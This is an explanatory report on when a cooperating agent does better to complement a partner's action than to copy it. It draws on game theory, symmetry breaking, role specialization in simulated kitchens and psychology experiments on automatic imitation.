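# Complementing a partner instead of copying one in human-AI cooperation

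## What does it mean to complement a partner instead of copying one?

In human-AI cooperation, an AI agent works on a task with a person. Much of the research concerns what the agent should do given what the person is doing. Sometimes the best choice is the same action, but often it is a *complementary action*, one that differs from the person's and adds what the task still needs.

Carrying a table through a doorway requires two people to copy each other in some ways and complement each other in others. Both have to lift at the same time and to the same height, or the table tips. Then one walks backwards through the door while the other walks forwards. If both walk forwards, they push against each other and the table doesn't move. *CoHuB* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for teams of humanoid robots, includes almost exactly this situation. Two robots carry a table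 from a bedroom to a living room. Both have the instruction to lift level with the partner, after which one leads backwards and the other follows forwards. A third robot opens the door and stands clear, a necessary role that is neither the same as carrying nor the opposite of it.

To complement a partner, a person has to do something different that also completes what the partner is doing. A carrier who lets go of a shared load is acting differently but not complementing the other carrier. Sartori and Betti (2015), in *Complementary actions*, a short review of the psychology and neuroscience, give the example of passing a mug. When someone holds out a mug by its handle, the other person takes it around the body with the whole hand. The two grasps differ, and the second completes the first. On their account, the second person has to anticipate what the first will do, produce a different movement,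 and fit the effects of the two together. Complementing a partner therefore takes at least as much attention to the partner as copying does.

### Three things "copying" can mean

The most literal sense of copying a partner is *action copying*, doing what the partner is seen to do. If two people are carrying a table and one lifts, the other lifts too, but if one walks backwards, the other also walks backwards, and they pull the table in opposite directions. *Causative role of left aIPS in coding shared goals* (Sacheli, Candidi and colleagues, 2015) gives the tango as another activity that action copying would ruin.

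Their two experiments also give some reason to think that complementing is a separate skill from copying. In total, 26 people grasped a bottle-shaped object in time with an avatar on a screen, taking either the same part of the bottle as the avatar or the other part. Beforehand, the researchers used magnetic stimulation to dampen activity in a small region of the left parietal cortex. Afterwards, people kept time with the avatar less well when they had to make the opposite grasp, but no worse than before when they had to make the same one. The grasps were identical in the two conditions, so the difficulty seems to lie in relating one's own movement to a different one. The second, smaller experiment repeated the pattern, though its comparison with stimulation at a control site fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The avatar was a recording that never adapted to anyone, so the task captures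 only a small part of real cooperation.

*Policy copying* is less visible. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a mover's policy might be to walk backwards through a doorway nine times out of ten. An agent copies a policy when it chooses by the same rule as its partner, so that both tend to make the same choice. It can do this without watching the partner. Two movers who habitually take the end nearest the door will bump into each other, even though neither has imitated the other's movements.

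*MindZero* (2026), a paper on AI helpers that infer a person's goal, includes a case where it matters whether the helper complements the person or copies them. The simulated person goes to the closer of two objects first. The helper predicts which object the person will go to, typically the closer one, and goes to the other. If the helper followed the person's rule from the same spot, both would go to the closer object, and one of them would make an unnecessary trip.

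Partners who follow the same rule can still act differently if their situations differ. If both carriers follow the rule "whoever is nearer the door goes first, backwards", one walks backwards and the other walks forwards. Copying a partner's policy causes trouble when the partners are in the same position, or when the rule doesn't distinguish their positions. Park and colleagues tested a shared policy on pairs of robots, where each robot saw only through its own camera and had no label for which robot it was. With a robot-control model called ACT, average success over eight two-robot tasks was 23.9%, compared with 27.9% when each robot had its own policy. Giving the shared policy both robots' camera views raised success to 26.4%. Park and colleagues suggest that the shared policy had trouble identifying which robot it was controlling. The results would fit that explanation, but they are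 weak evidence for it because the gaps are small and the effect of a wider view varied between models.

The last sense is *sharing the partner's goal*. Both carriers want the table in the living room. Sharing that goal doesn't determine what each carrier does or what rule each follows, though people sometimes call it being "on the same page" and then treat it as acting alike. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025), a survey on people working with language models, writes the shared goal as one utility function, a single score for how well things turned out, and gives the person and the model a policy each. The set-up doesn't require the two policies to match.

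In some cases the partners cannot follow the same rule. Suppose two people are carrying a table and only one of them knows which room it is going to. She walks backwards towards the room, and he feels the direction of the pull and walks forwards. They share a goal but take opposite actions, and they act on different information, since she chooses her movement based on the destination and he responds to her movement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies tasks with this structure. In an assistance game, only the person knows the shared goal, and the assistant must infer it. The person's policy maps her goal to an action, the assistant's policy maps that action to a response, and a single reward scores both policies. The assistant could not use the person's policy, because it requires knowing the goal.

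Two people carrying a couch can share a plan while each does a different part. Tison and Poirier (2021) use this example in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* to argue against the view that people communicate in order to align their mental states. The movers must lift together but then walk in opposite directions, so they expect different movements of themselves. Tison and Poirier grant that the two may have aligned on one plan ("the couch goes that way") and that their different movements follow from it. But they add that the movers keep talking after the plan is settled, with remarks such as "go forward, not backward", to steer each other's movements rather than to make their minds more alike.

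Both sides of the disagreement about what communication is for accept that one agreed plan can assign different actions to each partner. The distinction between complementing and copying depends only on this point, so we can use the example without settling the disagreement. Sacheli and colleagues describe a shared goal as something that partners hold in common and also divide into sub-goals. In the table example, one sub-goal is to push and the other is to pull.

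### The terms for a shared task

*Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) defines *joint action* as any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their environment. Its example, taken from an older psychology text, is two boys carrying a log that neither could move alone, so it makes no sense to credit either boy with carrying half of it.

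According to Knoblich and colleagues, a minimal plan for joint action includes the outcome, one's own part, and some awareness that the outcome needs a contribution from someone or something else. The plan doesn't have to specify who or what that is, or exactly what they will do. This is presumably enough for lifting a log on a count of three, but not for the doorway, where the right move depends on which way the other person is going.

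Game theory can describe the same situations more strictly. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) illustrates this with two drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise, they collide and each scores 0.

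The drivers need to make the same choice, but players who share a payoff don't always need to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) covers both games like the drivers' and "coordinated divergence" games, in which both players score 1 only if they choose differently. Two movers deciding who takes which end of a table are playing a divergence game, because their interests are identical but they have to choose different ends.

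A player's *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward given how the others behave. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (2025) uses essentially the same definition. When two people are carrying a table and one is walking backwards through the door, the other's best response is to walk forwards, but if one has put the table down to rest, the other's best response is probably to do the same.

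So the best response depends on the partner as well as on the task. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, make this precise by treating a partner with a fixed policy as part of the agent's environment. Write *s* for the current state of the task, *a* for the agent's action, *b* for the partner's action, *o* for what the partner observes and π for the partner's policy. The probability that the task moves to a new state *s′* is then

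P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, π) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) · π(*b* | *o*), summed over the partner's possible actions *b*.

What the agent can expect to happen is an average over the things its partner might do, weighted by how likely the partner is to do each one. A partner with different habits changes those weights, so the agent in effect faces a different environment, and its old policy may no longer be the best one.

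A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. Driving on the right is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts this with eating and sleeping, which everybody does but which are not conventions. It also gives David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on one.

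Rowers and drivers do the same thing as each other, but a convention can also assign people different roles. When a phone call drops and both people redial at once, neither gets through. The custom that the original caller redials and the other waits solves this, and so would the reverse custom. Usage of the word "convention" varies a little. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents on a game of matching a partner's choice over twenty trials. In one version every convention earns the same reward, and in others some earn more, so only the first version fits the strict sense of the word.

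A *novel partner* is one that the agent did not meet in training and has no prior agreement with, such as a neighbour who comes over to help with the table for the first time. Jing and colleagues call working with such partners ad hoc teamwork, as the field does. Conventions cause problems with novel partners because the agent can't tell in advance which one a partner follows.

### How an agent comes by its policy

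The rest of this report refers to two ways of training an agent. *Imitation learning* adjusts the agent's policy to match the choices in recordings of a demonstrator. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. *Reinforcement learning* lets the agent act, scores the results, and shifts its policy towards choices that earned more reward.

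An agent trained by imitation doesn't have to copy its partner, because the demonstrator and the partner can be different people. For *CoHuB*, human operators in virtual-reality headsets each steered one robot. A robot that learns from the operator who walked backwards will walk backwards, which complements a partner who walks forwards. However, it may not do the right thing with a partner who behaves differently from the one in the recordings.

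The benchmark's results do not settle the question. Park and colleagues tested seven kinds of policy, all trained on such demonstrations, and success rates on the table-through-the-door task ranged from 0% to 20%. But the robots also have to grip the table legs, keep their balance and work a door handle, and an attempt can fail at any of these.

### "Complementarity" in research on AI advice

A neighbouring field uses nearly the same word for something else. When a doctor consults an AI system about a skin lesion, researchers ask whether the doctor and the system together do better than either would alone, and they call this *complementarity*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual definition. Let L be the error on a set of cases with known answers. The team achieves complementarity if

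L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

Suppose the doctor misjudges 12 out of 100 lesions and the system misjudges 10. If they misjudge only 8 as a team, they have achieved complementarity. If they misjudge 11, the doctor has done better than without the system, but the team falls short of complementarity because the system makes fewer errors alone.

This test compares scores, and it can only be applied once the right answers are known. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, a doctor and a system that both perform badly can pass it by performing slightly less badly together. The test also doesn't measure whether the partners do different things. The doctor and the system may both be labelling the same picture, which is almost the same job. The carriers at the door complement each other without predicting any labels.

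The subject here is complementary action, not team accuracy in AI-advised decisions. The two questions are when a complementary action helps a shared task more than a matching one, and whether agents trained by imitation take the complementary role, including with people they have never met.

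## When does a shared task reward different actions, and when the same one?

Suppose two partners have two jobs to do, A and B, and each has to pick one without seeing the other's choice. One partner picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The team succeeds only if they pick different jobs.

Suppose a team succeeds only if its two members take different jobs, and the partner picks job A with probability 0.7 and job B with probability 0.3. If the agent copies this policy, the team succeeds with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Reversing the partner's odds, so that the agent picks B with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3, raises the chance of success to 0.58. The best response is to pick B every time, which succeeds whenever the partner picks A, with probability 0.7. If the agent can watch the partner choose first, taking the other job always succeeds, while copying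 the partner's action always fails.

Now suppose that each job needs both partners, so the team succeeds only if they pick the same one. Policy copying then succeeds with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The best response is to pick A every time, which again succeeds with probability 0.7. If the agent can see its partner's choice before acting, action copying always succeeds.

| What the agent does | Success if the jobs must differ | Success if the jobs must match |
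|---|---|---|
| Copies the partner's policy | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Plays the best response without watching | 0.70 (always B) | 0.70 (always A) |
| Watches, then does the same | 0 | 1 |
| Watches, then takes the other job | 1 | 0 |

The partner behaves the same way in both columns, so an agent can't tell from the partner's behaviour alone whether to copy it. It also has to know what the task rewards.

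How much policy copying hurts depends on the partner's habits. If the partner picks A with probability *p*, policy copying succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) when the jobs must differ, which is never more than one half. At *p* = 0.9, this is only 0.18, while the best response succeeds with probability 0.9. When the jobs must match, copying the same partner succeeds with probability 0.82. Copying the policy of someone with fixed habits therefore does little harm on a matching task but usually fails when the two need to do different jobs.

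### When the partner tosses a coin

If the partner picks each of two actions half the time, any policy the agent follows without seeing the partner's choice succeeds half the time. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar case with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. The taxis score 2 if they take different groups and 1 if they both drive to the same place. If both taxis must follow the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an average score of 1.5.

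Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because its partner is equally likely to make either trip. To reach 2, both have to change, in opposite directions. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this for common-payoff games. If players in interchangeable positions share a policy, and no small change to that policy would help, then no single player can do better by departing from it. Developers often train several agents with one shared policy. If training ends at the coin toss, retraining one agent while the other stays the same won't raise the score, but it may still help indirectly. One taxi can start to favour the home trip without lowering the score, and the other then does better by always driving to work.

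If each group is large enough to need both taxis, the taxis score 1 for driving to the same place and 0 for splitting up, so the coin toss becomes the worst policy they could share.

Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric games with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions, to see how often the best shared policy involves randomizing. The best shared policy they found was random in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. In those cases, the players could have done better by using different policies. I wouldn't use these percentages as estimates for kitchens or warehouses, because games with random payoffs aren't a sample of real tasks.

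Even when dividing the work would be worth more, it can be too risky if agents have to choose their roles at random. Emmons and colleagues give the example of ten robots that score 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Any other combination scores 0. If the robots share a policy, their best chance of getting one *b* and nine *c*'s is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, when each chooses *b* one time in ten. Dividing the work would have to score about 2.6 times as much as all choosing *a* to justify the risk.

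### How often can independent choices differ?

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give bounds for any number of agents. Suppose that *N* agents each pick one of *K* targets at the same moment, and that they draw independently from the same probability distribution. The probability that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

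This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that nobody in a room shares a birthday. The agents reach the bound when they pick every target with equal probability, and favouring any target makes a collision more likely. The probability that they all pick the *same* target, however, can reach 1 if they all put their whole probability on one target.

With two agents and eight targets, the bound on picking differently is 7/8. To clear all eight targets in four steps, the agents must split successfully with eight, six, four and two targets left, so the chance is at most

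7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

More intelligent agents face the same limit, because it depends only on the numbers of agents and targets. However, the figure of 0.27 applies to agents that keep drawing from the same distribution after the first step. Once they have taken different targets, their histories differ, so they could use a rule such as "whoever took the target higher on the list works through the top half of what remains". If both did, every later step would succeed and the overall chance of success would be 7/8.

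A second result from Yuan and colleagues covers agents with different policies. It uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, written δ, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if there is no target that both agents might pick. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two agents' probabilities for each target, add these up to get the overlap, and subtract the overlap from 1. In the two-job example, the partner's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and those of an agent that always picks B are 0 and 1. The overlap is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so δ = 0.7. For two agents choosing independently, the bounds are

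P(different targets) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/*K*

P(same target) ≤ 1 − δ.

The agents need δ = 1 to be certain of dividing the targets and δ = 0 to be certain of meeting at one. With more than two agents, the most similar pair limits how reliably they can divide the targets, and the least similar pair limits how reliably they can meet. Identical policies don't guarantee a meeting, though, because two agents that both choose evenly among eight targets will pick the same one only one time in eight.

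One task can include some jobs that reward the same action and others that reward different ones. Yuan and colleagues describe a table with light balls, which one robot has to pick up alone, and heavy balls, which need both robots. No fixed degree of similarity between the robots' policies works for the whole task, because the robots need to act alike for the heavy balls and differently for the light ones.

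### What makes partners take different parts?

*Symmetry breaking* is how agents in the same position come to take different parts. Something has to distinguish them, and the simplest option is a role assigned in advance. For two agents, one bit of information is enough, for example "you are the leader and I am the follower". But the agents also need a rule that connects the label to a job, since being the "leader" doesn't determine who washes up. Yuan and colleagues' language-model agents kept colliding when they had such labels but no method for using them to divide the work.

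Position can do the same thing without labels. Benerink, Zaal and colleagues (2016), in *Playing 'Pong' Together*, had six pairs of students play a video game in which one player had to intercept each falling ball with an on-screen paddle. If the paddles touched, both disintegrated. A curtain separated the players, and they wore earplugs and headphones, so they could coordinate only through what they saw on the screen. They intercepted 91.3% of the balls and collided only six times in 1,200 trials.

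The players divided the screen into left and right parts with a fuzzy boundary. When a ball fell between them, both often started to move and then one gave up. Benerink and colleagues reproduced the general pattern, including when players gave up, with a simulation in which the decision depended on the changing angles between the two paddles and the ball. This suggests the players didn't need a settled plan for every ball, because their movements gave them enough information to decide who would take it as they went. It helped that they started on opposite sides and had a second or more to adjust.

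The order of moves also breaks symmetry. If one partner goes first and the other can watch, the second can take whatever is left. But identical agents must then agree on who goes first, and Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, show that this is the same problem as choosing different actions. In their model, agents that share random numbers are exactly as likely to agree on an order as to all choose different actions. They also cite Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry by deterministic rules.

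In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws a random number at every step and announces it to the others. Agents with lower numbers then take account of those with higher ones. In a game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions, agents using this method succeeded every time, while agents without it succeeded about half the time. If two agents each choose privately at random, taking one of the two actions with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. Announcing the random numbers removes that limit unless the numbers tie, which happens less than once in a thousand draws when each agent uses ten random bits.

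The agents must also use the random numbers consistently. When Patil and colleagues replaced their ordering with ordinary random noise inside the network, the agents won no games in a test on unfamiliar combat scenarios.

Two people can divide two jobs by talking, but they might both say the same thing. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, explains that in the standard game theory models, players choose their messages at random and use any difference between them to assign the jobs. With enough possible messages, the players' choices almost always differ. But the players still have to agree on what each combination of messages means. A shared language largely solves this problem, because both partners already know what "I'll wash" means.

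Partners who repeat a task without communicating can use chance and memory to choose different jobs. Bhaskar discusses an argument by the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller that we can apply to the two jobs. In the first round, each partner tosses a coin to choose a job. If they choose different jobs, their histories now differ, so they can keep those jobs in the second round. If they choose the same job, they toss again. This raises the chance of success in the second round from 1/2 to 3/4.

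Swapping jobs after a successful round would work as well as keeping them, so the partners must also coordinate on which to do. If one keeps the same job and the other swaps, they collide after every success, and the chance of success in the second round falls to 1/4. If one partner is equally likely to keep or swap, the average returns to 1/2, so remembering the first round doesn't help the pair. To benefit from their history, they need a shared convention for using it, which they can't get from the history alone.

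Bhaskar proposes that a slight conflict of interest can help partners coordinate. Suppose both partners prefer job A because it is worth twice as much to whoever does it, and they play two equally important rounds. If they expect to keep their jobs after a success, both have a strong reason to take A in the first round, and they choose different jobs in that round about 41% of the time. If they expect to swap, each gets a turn at A, and the figure rises to 50%, which gives them a reason to prefer swapping. Partners in a common-payoff game lack this reason because every successful arrangement gives them the same reward.

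### When one partner is faster

So far it hasn't mattered who does which job, but it usually does when the partners have different skills. Suppose a person needs 6 minutes to chop some vegetables and 4 minutes to wash the dishes, while a helper needs 2 minutes to chop and 3 to wash. If each job needs one worker from start to finish, the helper should chop while the person washes, and both jobs are done in 4 minutes. If they swap jobs, the pair needs 6 minutes, which is longer than the 5 minutes the helper would need to do both alone.

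| Arrangement | Time until both jobs are done |
|---|---|
| The person does both | 10 minutes |
| The person chops and the helper washes | 6 minutes |
| The helper does both | 5 minutes |
| The person washes and the helper chops | 4 minutes |
| They do both jobs side by side | about 3.2 minutes |
| The person washes and the helper chops, then joins in | about 2.9 minutes |

The helper is three times as fast as the person at chopping but only a third faster at washing, so economists would say it has a *comparative advantage* in chopping. The person has a comparative advantage in washing, despite being the slower washer. An agent that took every job it could do better than its partner would take both.

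The last two rows assume that the partners can share a job freely. Working side by side, they chop 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 of the vegetables per minute and finish in 1.5 minutes. They then wash 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 of the dishes per minute and finish in another 1.7 minutes. If they divide the jobs first, the helper finishes chopping after 2 minutes, with half the dishes still dirty, and the two of them wash the rest in under a minute. A good division therefore saves only about 20 seconds over working side by side, compared with the two minutes it saves over a bad division when the jobs can't be shared.

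Some cases fall in between. With one chopping board and one sink, the partners can't do the same job at the same time, but they can swap jobs. If the helper washes for 2 minutes while the person chops, and then they swap, they finish after about 3.3 minutes. They do different things at every moment, though neither has a fixed role.

The best arrangement also depends on what the team is trying to save. If the aim is to minimize total work time, the helper should do everything, which takes 5 minutes instead of 2 + 4 = 6. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* summarizes earlier results as showing that people reliably choose the actions that take the least total effort for the pair, even when this means more effort for one of them. In *Computing Joint Action Costs*, 55 of 60 pairs took longer on trials where they departed from this pattern, averaging 4.78 seconds instead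 of 4.55, but such trials were too rare for a statistical test.

Splitting a task equally is often wrong when partners differ in ability. *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, a review of experiments in which two people look for something on a screen, reports that pairs often search about half the screen each, and that this is optimal only if they search equally well. If one person is twice as fast, that person should search two thirds of the screen.

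Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, turn the question of how far partners can share work into a formula. They adapt Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate how much faster a program runs on several processors. For two equally skilled workers, the speed-up from having both do every part of the task is

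*S* = 1 / Σ(*fᵢ*/*sᵢ*),

where *fᵢ* is the fraction of the total time that part *i* takes, and *sᵢ* is 2 if both can work on that part at once and 1 if they can't. If cooking takes half the time and there is only one pot, *S* = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33. With two pots it would be 2. A low value means that there is little to gain from both doing everything, and more reason for *role specialization*, a stable division in which each partner supplies a different part of the joint action.

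A test of the formula used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents prepare and deliver soup. Pairs of agents trained together in 3,200 kitchens and were scored on how different their actions were, from 0 for the same mix of actions to 1 for no overlap. Agents specialized less in kitchens where the formula predicted a larger gain from sharing. The correlation between predicted gain and specialization was −0.49, and it was −0.67 in a second experiment with small kitchens of equal size. Narrow passages made the agents specialize more, and extra pots made them specialize less.

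The formula leaves out differences in skill and the possibility of switching roles, both of which changed the answer in the chopping example. Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that agents specialized more as the number of possible situations grew, even where doing everything in parallel should have been faster. They suggest this happens because a narrow role is easier to learn. If so, seeing two trained agents divide a task is only weak evidence that the task rewards dividing it.

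## Do people imitate a partner even when the task calls for something else?

Even when two people know that a task rewards different actions, seeing one of them act might pull the other towards the same action. Psychologists call this pull *automatic imitation*. *Automatic Imitation* (Heyes, 2011) defines it as an effect in which seeing an action irrelevant to the task makes a similar movement easier to produce and a different one harder. This can happen without any visible copying.

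In the standard test, a person holds down two keys with the index and middle fingers. They lift the index finger when a 1 appears on a screen and the middle finger when a 2 appears. At the same moment, a hand on the screen lifts one of its own fingers. The hand is irrelevant to the task, but people respond faster when it lifts the same finger as they do. *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated* reports that 196 people on a test of automatic imitation took an average of 426 milliseconds to respond when the actions matched, 473 when they differed and 451 on neutral trials. Compared with neutral trials, they were about 25 milliseconds faster when the actions matched and about 21 milliseconds slower when they differed.

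A meta-analysis of 226 experiments on automatic imitation found that people respond more slowly when the action they see differs from the one they have to make. The average effect was 0.95 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.02), which is the average slowdown divided by how much the slowdown varies from person to person. If the slowdowns follow a bell curve, about five people in six respond more slowly when the actions differ. The effect was weaker for actions with a goal, the kind people usually make when they cooperate.

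Some of the effect may come from where the finger appears rather than from imitation, because a finger moving on the left of the screen could draw a response on the left. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2026), in *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation*, separated the two influences by testing 4,447 people in 22 countries and showing the hand in mirror image on half the trials. They estimated that people responded about 44 milliseconds faster when the moving finger was on the same side as their own, but only about 6 milliseconds faster when it was the same finger. The same-finger effect appeared in all 22 countries when the side also matched, so the tendency to imitate seems widespread but small.

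The test is also a poor measure of mimicry, the habit of picking up a companion's gestures. *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated* reports that people who mimic more don't tend to show more automatic imitation, so any social benefits of mimicry can't be assumed to apply to the latter.

### Experiments that reversed the effect

In *Understanding action beyond imitation* (2008), van Schie, van Waterschoot and Bekkering found that a task calling for complementary actions could reverse automatic imitation. People watched a figure on a screen grasp an object by its thin top with finger and thumb or by its thick base with the whole hand. In one task they made the same grasp, and in the other they made the opposite one. On 40% of trials the object changed colour, and they had to choose their grasp by the colour alone. These trials tested whether the figure's grasp still affected people's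 responses when it was irrelevant to the task.

On colour trials, people responded faster when their grasp matched the figure's during the imitation task, but faster when it differed during the complementary task. Responses in the second of the 2008 experiments averaged 576 milliseconds, and the sample was apparently 16 people, judging by the statistics in a follow-up. The follow-up, *Understanding the flexibility of action–perception coupling* (Poljac, van Schie and Bekkering, 2009), tried to explain the reversal.

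One possible explanation was learning. On Heyes's theory, people imitate because they have spent their lives seeing movements while making the same ones, so practice at responding with the opposite movement should weaken or reverse the habit. In 2007, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes had reported such a reversal after training. The other was interference between tasks. Someone who is ready to answer a finger-and-thumb grasp with a whole-hand grasp may start preparing the whole-hand grasp as soon as they see the other one, even on a trial where only the colour counts.

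Poljac and colleagues gave 20 students more practice than before, with 192 trials of each main task instead of 120. But they moved the colour trials into separate runs of six and announced each run in advance, so that people could stop thinking about the other rule. The reversal disappeared, which should not have happened if practice had caused it. On colour trials, people took 464 milliseconds to make the same grasp as the figure and 476 to make the opposite one, and this gap didn't depend significantly on the main task (p = 0.15).

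Poljac and colleagues conclude that learned associations can't adequately explain the reversal. They think it depends on keeping the main task's rule active, though they grant that their evidence is indirect. A defender of the learning theory could reply that people learn some associations only for a particular context, and that an announced run of colour trials is a different context. Schmitz, Wahn and Krüger (2023), in *Attention allocation in complementary joint action*, list the 2009 paper among studies that reversed automatic imitation, but the colour trials in the 2009 paper showed the ordinary imitation effect.

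The tendency to imitate slowed the students by about 12 milliseconds, but they chose the wrong grip on fewer than 1% of trials.

A later experiment suggests that the reversal may not depend on having a partner. In *How Frontoparietal Brain Regions Mediate Imitative and Complementary Actions*, Ocampo, Kritikos and Cunnington (2011) used a similar design with 12 people, who watched a hand reach for a wineglass in one condition and saw an arrow pointing up or down in another. Their average times on colour trials, in milliseconds, were as follows.

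| What people saw | Main task | Response matched what they saw | Response differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Do the same | 631 | 709 |
| Hand | Do the opposite | 696 | 641 |
| Arrow | Do the same | 583 | 682 |
| Arrow | Do the opposite | 654 | 623 |

The times reversed for arrows as well as for hands, and the type of cue made no significant difference to the pattern. The reversal shows that people can prepare to do the opposite of what they see. Since it also occurred with arrows, which aren't partners, it isn't evidence that people are thinking about a partner's contribution.

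Some complementary responses may come from everyday habit. Faber, van Elk and Jonas (2016), in *Complementary Hand Responses Occur in Both Peri- and Extrapersonal Space*, asked people to mirror or complement an actor's fist or open hand. In three studies, people were faster and more accurate when they complemented the gesture. Sartori and Betti suggest that memory links some actions to their usual social responses, as when an outstretched palm prompts someone to offer a coin. If so, people can learn to complement the same way they learn to imitate.

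### Followers and shared goals

Responding to a picture leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult, including timing. In two experiments summarized by Schmitz and colleagues, Sacheli's group paired people as leader and follower and had them grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. The leader used either a finger-and-thumb grip or a whole-hand grip, and the follower had to use the other one. In successful interactions, neither partner's movements showed signs of imitation.

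However, a follower's hand can drift towards the leader's movement without making their timing worse. In the avatar experiments, every participant was a follower, grasping a bottle-shaped object in time with a recorded figure. Sacheli and colleagues found that when participants reached for the lower part of the object while the avatar reached for the upper part, their wrists took a higher path than when both reached for the lower part. Participants also opened their fingers wider on the way to a narrow grip if the avatar was making a wide one. Yet in the control conditions, they kept time with the avatar about equally well whether they were imitating or complementing it.

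Sacheli, Arcangeli and Paulesu (2018), in *Evidence for a dyadic motor plan in joint action*, tested whether a shared goal removes the interference. Participants took turns with a virtual partner to play notes on a cube. Grasping the sides played a C and pressing the top played a G. In one condition, the two players alternated notes to produce a four-note melody the participant had learned. In the other, the participant played a given pair of notes and the partner's notes were irrelevant. The researchers scored performance by dividing response time by accuracy, so a lower score is better.

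Without a shared melody, the 23 participants in the second experiment scored 889 when their partner's movement differed from theirs and 869 when it matched, which is the usual disadvantage of mismatched movements. This disadvantage disappeared with a shared melody, when they scored 1,012 for different movements and 1,076 for matching ones. A first experiment with 25 people also found the disadvantage only when there was no shared melody.

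The second experiment also reversed the partner's notes on half the trials, so that grasping the cube played a G. This made no difference when people were playing their own notes, but they did much worse when they shared a melody, with their average score rising from 959 to 1,130. They had apparently seen the partner's hand move and predicted the note that should follow. This suggests that people attend to what a partner's movement will contribute to the result, instead of copying the movement itself. But only the cue in the shared condition showed participants what the partner was about to play, so some of the benefit could come from knowing what to expect.

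A shared goal can also increase interference. Schmitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Della Gatta and co-workers in which people drew lines while watching someone else draw circles. The circles distorted their lines more when the two people shared a goal. Della Gatta attributes this to people planning both drawings almost as if they were making them with their own two hands, which is hard when one hand draws a line and the other a circle. If this is right, planning both people's movements can help or hurt, depending on whether the movements are easy to combine.

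Most of these experiments used a partner on a screen, and a live partner might be harder to ignore. *Simulating My Own or Others Action Plans?* points out that this difference may matter, because the studies it cites as evidence of involuntary imitation used live partners, while those it cites as evidence against it used a partner on a monitor.

### What the brain evidence can show

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform the same action. Researchers have looked for a similar system in people, and the evidence is mixed on what it does when people complement a partner's action instead of copying it.

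Newman-Norlund, van Schie and colleagues (2007) scanned people as they prepared to grasp an object after watching someone else do so. According to Ocampo and colleagues, areas in the right parietal and frontal cortex were more active when people prepared a different grasp from the one they had seen. Newman-Norlund's team took this to mean that the mirror system responds to the broad goal of an action rather than to the type of grip. But Sartori and Betti note that researchers also associate activity in the right frontal area with inhibition. The increased activity could therefore mean that people were fitting their action to their partner's or that they were stopping themselves from copying it.

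Ocampo and colleagues found nearly the opposite for hands. In the imitation task, the two areas they studied were more active when people made the *same* grasp as the hand they saw, but in the complementary task there was no difference. For arrows, activity was greater when people responded differently, but again only when the main task was to do the same. The teams may have measured different things. Newman-Norlund's analysis combined the imitative and complementary tasks, while Ocampo's looked for differences between them, and the frontal areas in the two studies weren't in quite the same place. Ocampo's frontal result also fell short of the usual threshold after correction for the number of comparisons, and the team warns that 12 people may have been too few.

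The behavioural results are also a reason for caution about using the scans to judge what people found difficult. In the complementary task, people were about 55 milliseconds slower to make the same grasp as the hand, but the scans showed no matching difference in brain activity. The mismatch could come from a lack of sensitivity, or from technical problems that forced the team to measure response times in a separate session.

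Sartori and Betti describe an experiment with live partners that supports the idea that different brain networks play different roles in cooperation. People in a scanner cooperated with an experimenter, performed the same actions alone, or just watched. Some brain areas were more active during cooperation than during acting alone and watching combined. They interpret this to mean that one network puts seen and performed actions into a common form, and another combines them to reach the shared goal.

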